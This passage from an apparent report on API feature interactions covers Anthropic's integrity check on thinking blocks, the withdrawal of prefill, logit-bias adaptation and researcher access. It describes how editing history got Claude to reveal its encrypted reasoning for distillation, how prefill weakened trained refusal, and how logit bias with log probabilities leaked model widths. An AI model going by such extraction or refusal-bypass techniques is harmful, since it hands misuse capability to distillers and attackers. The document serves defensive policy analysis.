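The rule also has to suit the domain. Taking the lowest speed works because driving too slowly is usually safer than driving too fast, though not on a level crossing. And the rule applies only when features set conflicting values, which logit bias and log probabilities did not. Each did what the developer requested, and the harm came from what the developer could learn by using both.

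Telephone engineers developed more general schemes. In Jackson and Zave's 1998 design, each feature is a separate component, and the network links the components a call needs into a chain. Each component acts on a signal or passes it along. If call waiting is closer to the subscriber's telephone than call forwarding, it can handle a second call without reporting that the line is busy, so forwarding never starts. The result is predictable, but someone still has to choose the order. Calder and colleagues also review designs in which a central feature manager chooses between features, or software agents negotiate for the people on the call.

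Another default is to ask the user. Kästner and colleagues give the example of Android, which asks the user to choose an app when several could play a video. Anthropic's managed agents have a similar option for tools. Under a policy that Anthropic added in September 2026, the server evaluates each tool call and then runs it, denies it or pauses for approval. The shop could have a person approve any refund above £50. If it asked about every refund, the staff might soon approve them without reading them.

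### Anthropic's check on thinking blocks

Anthropic's handling of thinking blocks shows how much work a remedy can take when customers use both features constantly. *Preserved thinking*, an article in Anthropic's help centre, explains that developers send the encrypted blocks back with the rest of the conversation and, until September 2026, could freely edit everything around them. According to Anthropic, a user who edited the conversation before a thinking block could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning.

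The encryption and the editable history each worked as intended. But the safety assumption was that Claude would read a block only in the conversation that produced it, and editing the history made that assumption false.

Anthropic worries about distillation from Claude's reasoning. A model trained on that reasoning can gain capabilities it wouldn't otherwise have, without Claude's safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks and weapons development. Anthropic calls the editing technique common and publicly documented, and says that distillation campaigns often use thousands of fake accounts. It gives no figure for how much reasoning leaked this way, so outsiders can see why the combination was dangerous but can't verify the scale of the problem.

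The API now checks that nothing before a thinking block has changed. A developer can still rewrite any part of the history if the request leaves out the thinking blocks that come after the change.

Anthropic introduced the check with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, at first enforcing it only for accounts created on or after 31 August. It says it started with new accounts because it sees the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse there. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 followed over the next five weeks with the same cut-off date. Anthropic first enforced the check for every account on 9 November, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Established customers had about ten weeks to prepare, but they could keep editing histories on the earlier models.

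During those weeks the API recorded mismatches from older accounts on Fable 5.1 without acting on them, and from 14 September developers could ask to see these records. They could also opt in to the full check to test their software. Anthropic warned that a tool people run with their own accounts could work for its developer but fail for its users, because the developer's account is probably old and the users' accounts may be new.

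When a block fails the check, the API returns an error by default, and resending the same request won't clear it. If the developer has chosen to drop blocks instead, the API removes the mismatched block and every later one, and Claude answers without that reasoning. The developer might not notice unless they read the part of the response that lists the dropped blocks. Anthropic recommends dropping blocks only as a stopgap, because it can significantly increase the number of tokens Claude writes.

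The work falls mainly on developers whose own code manages the conversation. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, handles the blocks itself, as do its other products. Anthropic lists the edits that fail and what to do instead:

| Edit that fails the check | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Updating the date in the system prompt | Add a new system message with the date |
| Adding or removing a tool | Add a message that makes the change |
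| Deleting old tool results or summarising early turns | Have Anthropic's servers shorten the history |
| Inserting a reminder and deleting it a turn later | Mark the reminder as lasting one turn, and leave it in the history |
| Linking to an image that later changes | Upload the image once |

Several of the replacements were still in beta when the check began, but they can save developers money. Editing early parts of a conversation stops the API from reusing text it has already processed. On Fable 5.1, 100,000 tokens of conversation cost $1 at the ordinary input price and 2.5 cents when reused. Developers who edited the history on every request were therefore already paying more before the check existed.

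Intermediaries make it harder to predict whether a request will fail. OpenRouter says that only some providers enforce the check, and that the rest may start to. It passes the errors on and drops blocks only if the developer asks, so the same code could work one day and fail the next.

### Dependencies that the check creates

Suppose a customer types a card number into a shop's chat, and the shop later deletes it from the stored conversation. Claude may have repeated the number in its reasoning, and the shop can't check because the thinking blocks are encrypted. Under Anthropic's developer guide, *Preserved thinking*, anyone who removes secrets, personal data or injected text must also remove every thinking block after the point where that content first appears. If the number appeared in the third of twenty turns, the shop must remove nearly all the reasoning.

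The setting that drops mismatched blocks only keeps them out of a particular request. The API doesn't change the developer's own copy of the conversation, so the shop would still be storing the encrypted blocks, possibly with the card number inside.

A thinking block is also tied to the model that produced it, so the restriction affects what happens after a refusal. Anthropic says none of the permitted fallback models can read the refusing model's thinking. Suppose the first model had concluded, after reasoning over ten turns, that a customer wasn't entitled to a refund. The fallback model receives the messages but not that reasoning, and might decide differently. A reviewer who tests the fallback only with single requests would miss this problem.

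Even the recommended replacements create a dependency. Developers can change instructions by adding system messages partway through a conversation, but some models don't accept them. Anthropic tells developers to leave the messages out of requests to such a model, keep them in the stored history, and restore them when the conversation returns to a model that accepts them. If developers forget to restore them, the request can fail because the history has changed.

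On the 5.2 models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, thinking blocks work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. Anthropic says this helps protect the reasoning in leaked transcripts and makes it harder for distillers to move their transcripts to new accounts after a ban. But if a company moves to an unlinked account for ordinary business reasons, its assistant loses its earlier reasoning, and the company gets no error either. The reviewer should add deletion, fallback, model changes and account changes to the inventory's row for thinking blocks, and test them again whenever the check changes.

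### The end of prefill

In January 2025, Anthropic extended prefill to conversations with tools. Anthropic's older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, says a few prefilled sentences can vastly improve Claude's performance in some cases. But Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, doesn't support prefill, and neither do later models.

The Fable 5.1 migration guide tells developers to use system prompt instructions instead of prefill, without giving a reason. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains that models have become intelligent enough, and good enough at following instructions, that most uses of prefill no longer require it. Removing prefill also ends its interaction with trained refusal on the affected models, but the stated reason concerns usefulness and isn't evidence that Anthropic removed it for safety.

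Anthropic suggests a replacement for each of the main uses of prefill. Developers who prefilled an opening brace to get JSON can use structured outputs. Those who wanted to skip a preamble can say so in the system prompt and delete any that still appears. To continue an interrupted reply, they can quote its last words in a new user message. For developers who used prefill to get around unnecessary refusals, Anthropic says Claude is now much better at refusing appropriately, so clear prompting should be enough.

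These replacements for prefill offer different degrees of control. Structured outputs can guarantee a format, but an instruction to stay in character only makes it likely that the model will. Prefill fixed the first words exactly, so a developer who depended on it for something other than data now has to test how often the model follows the instruction.

Agno, which makes a framework for building agents, reports in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) that the change caused silent failures or malformed requests when a conversation ended with the assistant's turn. Agno now adds a user message in these cases, which makes the request valid, but the model then starts a new turn instead of continuing the text.

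Older models still support prefill, so developers could avoid the change by staying on one until Anthropic retires it. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5's retirement for 30 November 2026. As long as any older model remains available, the reviewer has to test prefill together with trained refusal on that model.

### What customers lose

*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) helps to show what customers would lose if providers removed logit bias. It describes a way to adapt a model to a task without changing its weights. The model first answers many practice questions, and a program marks the answers. The team then counts each appearance of a token in a correct answer as 1 divided by the probability the model gave that token. An appearance at 50% counts as 2 and one at 1% counts as 100, so a token doesn't score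 highly just because the model uses it often. After some smoothing, the logarithm of each token's score becomes its bias, and the same biases apply at every step of every reply.

The gains were small. On 5,000 problems from a mathematics benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. On a set of school-level word problems, it rose by less than one percentage point, well within the margin of error. On difficult science questions, it rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, which looks like a larger gain but amounts to three more correct answers out of 45. When the team trained the biases to shorten replies instead, replies became 8% shorter for Llama and 5% shorter for a Gemma model, but barely changed for a Qwen model. Fine-tuning, by comparison, shortened Llama's replies by about half.

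The method uses a fixed bias that can't respond to context, so Cohen and colleagues present it as a lightweight option for people who can't fine-tune. More customers may be in that position as OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service. But the experiments used open models, so they don't show that the method would work within the limits of a commercial API.

The method also shows why the exact wording of a restriction matters. It needs both token probabilities and logit bias, but never in the same request. The practice answers need probabilities without any bias, and the finished biases can be used without probabilities. A rule against combining the two features in one request would therefore not stop the method, and neither would OpenAI's fix, which kept the bias from affecting the returned log probabilities. Removing either feature from the service would stop the method.

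### What outside researchers lose

Outside researchers discovered several of the failures that reviewers now test for. Carlini and colleagues needed logit bias to do so, and Pelrine and colleagues needed a fine-tuning endpoint. When a provider withdraws a setting, researchers can often study it only on open models. Results can differ greatly between those models, as they did in Coalson and Hong's prefill test, where nobody could have used them to predict a closed model's result.

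Prefill still matters after a provider stops customers from using it, because anyone who steals the weights can start the reply however they like. Weight theft is one of the routes that Google DeepMind plans to test. A refusal that depends on its first few words may also fail for reasons unrelated to prefill.

As a compromise, the provider can keep the setting available only to approved researchers, who use it under their own names, with logging, a limit on requests, and an agreed date for publishing any weakness they find. The provider can then learn about weaknesses without offering the setting to everyone. OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to test its models in much this way.

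Researchers can request continued access to retired models such as Claude Opus 3 and Claude Opus 4.1 through Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program. This is useful for repeating old experiments, and both models predate the end of prefill. However, Anthropic's announcements of this access don't offer withdrawn settings on current models.

Restricted access is an imperfect substitute for open access. The company decides who may look for its faults, and researchers who want to keep their access may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass it. Conditions on access can also limit what the public learns, as when OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues to withhold two models' widths.

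A small approved group will also miss things. Finlayson and colleagues, who found the same leak independently, used features open to any customer and might never have looked under restricted access. The provider can reduce these problems by having an independent body choose the researchers, publishing the criteria and answering applications by a deadline. Approved accounts would still need protection, because a stolen login would give an attacker the setting that the provider had withdrawn.

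### Choosing a remedy

The reviewer needs to judge how severe the harm would be, how strong the evidence is, how much legitimate use a restriction would end, and how easily the provider can enforce it. Severity and strength of evidence need separate judgments because a frightening result may rest on a weak test. Suppose a pair of features has an estimated 10% chance of causing £2 million of harm in the next month. The expected harm is £200,000, so a month's ban on combining them that costs customers £50,000 is worthwhile. If better tests then lower the estimate to 1%, the expected harm falls to £20,000 and the provider should lift the ban.

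Such estimates are rough, and they understate the case for caution when the harm is irreversible. A provider can restore a restricted feature later, but it can't take back leaked reasoning or weights. This favours restricting the combination early and narrowly while testing continues.

Each restriction should also have a stated condition for relaxing it and a date for checking whether that condition holds. Otherwise it may continue to limit customers after a new model has made it unnecessary. This table applies the five considerations to cases from the earlier tests. The ratings and suggested remedies are judgements, and a provider with its own data might reasonably change them.

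| Combination | Severity | Confidence | Legitimate use | Ease of enforcement | Way back | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit bias and log probabilities | Moderate: part of the weights leaks | High: OpenAI confirmed the widths | Some for the pair, more for each alone | Easy: compare two settings | A model whose scores don't reveal its last layer | Keep both, but separate them |
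| Edited history and thinking blocks | High, by Anthropic's account | Moderate: clear mechanism, no published rate | Very common | Harder: compare context across requests | Relax the check if edits no longer expose reasoning | Check the context, warn customers and phase it in |
| Prefill and trained refusal | High on models that then comply | High for some open models, unknown for untested ones | Broad, though replacements exist | Easy: reject the request | The model passes refusal tests with prefilled openings | Withdraw it from models that fail, with research access |
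| Customers' emails and refunds | Moderate: limited by the size of refunds | Moderate: a similar failure demonstrated, no rate | Central to the shop's service | Easy: check each refund in code | Raise the approval limit after clean tests | Isolate the email reader and require approval for large refunds |
| Health data and cached schemas | High for patients | High: documented behaviour | Little: the data can go in the prompt | Hard: health data looks like other text | Extend the health-data protection to the cache | Forbid it in writing and check schemas before sending |
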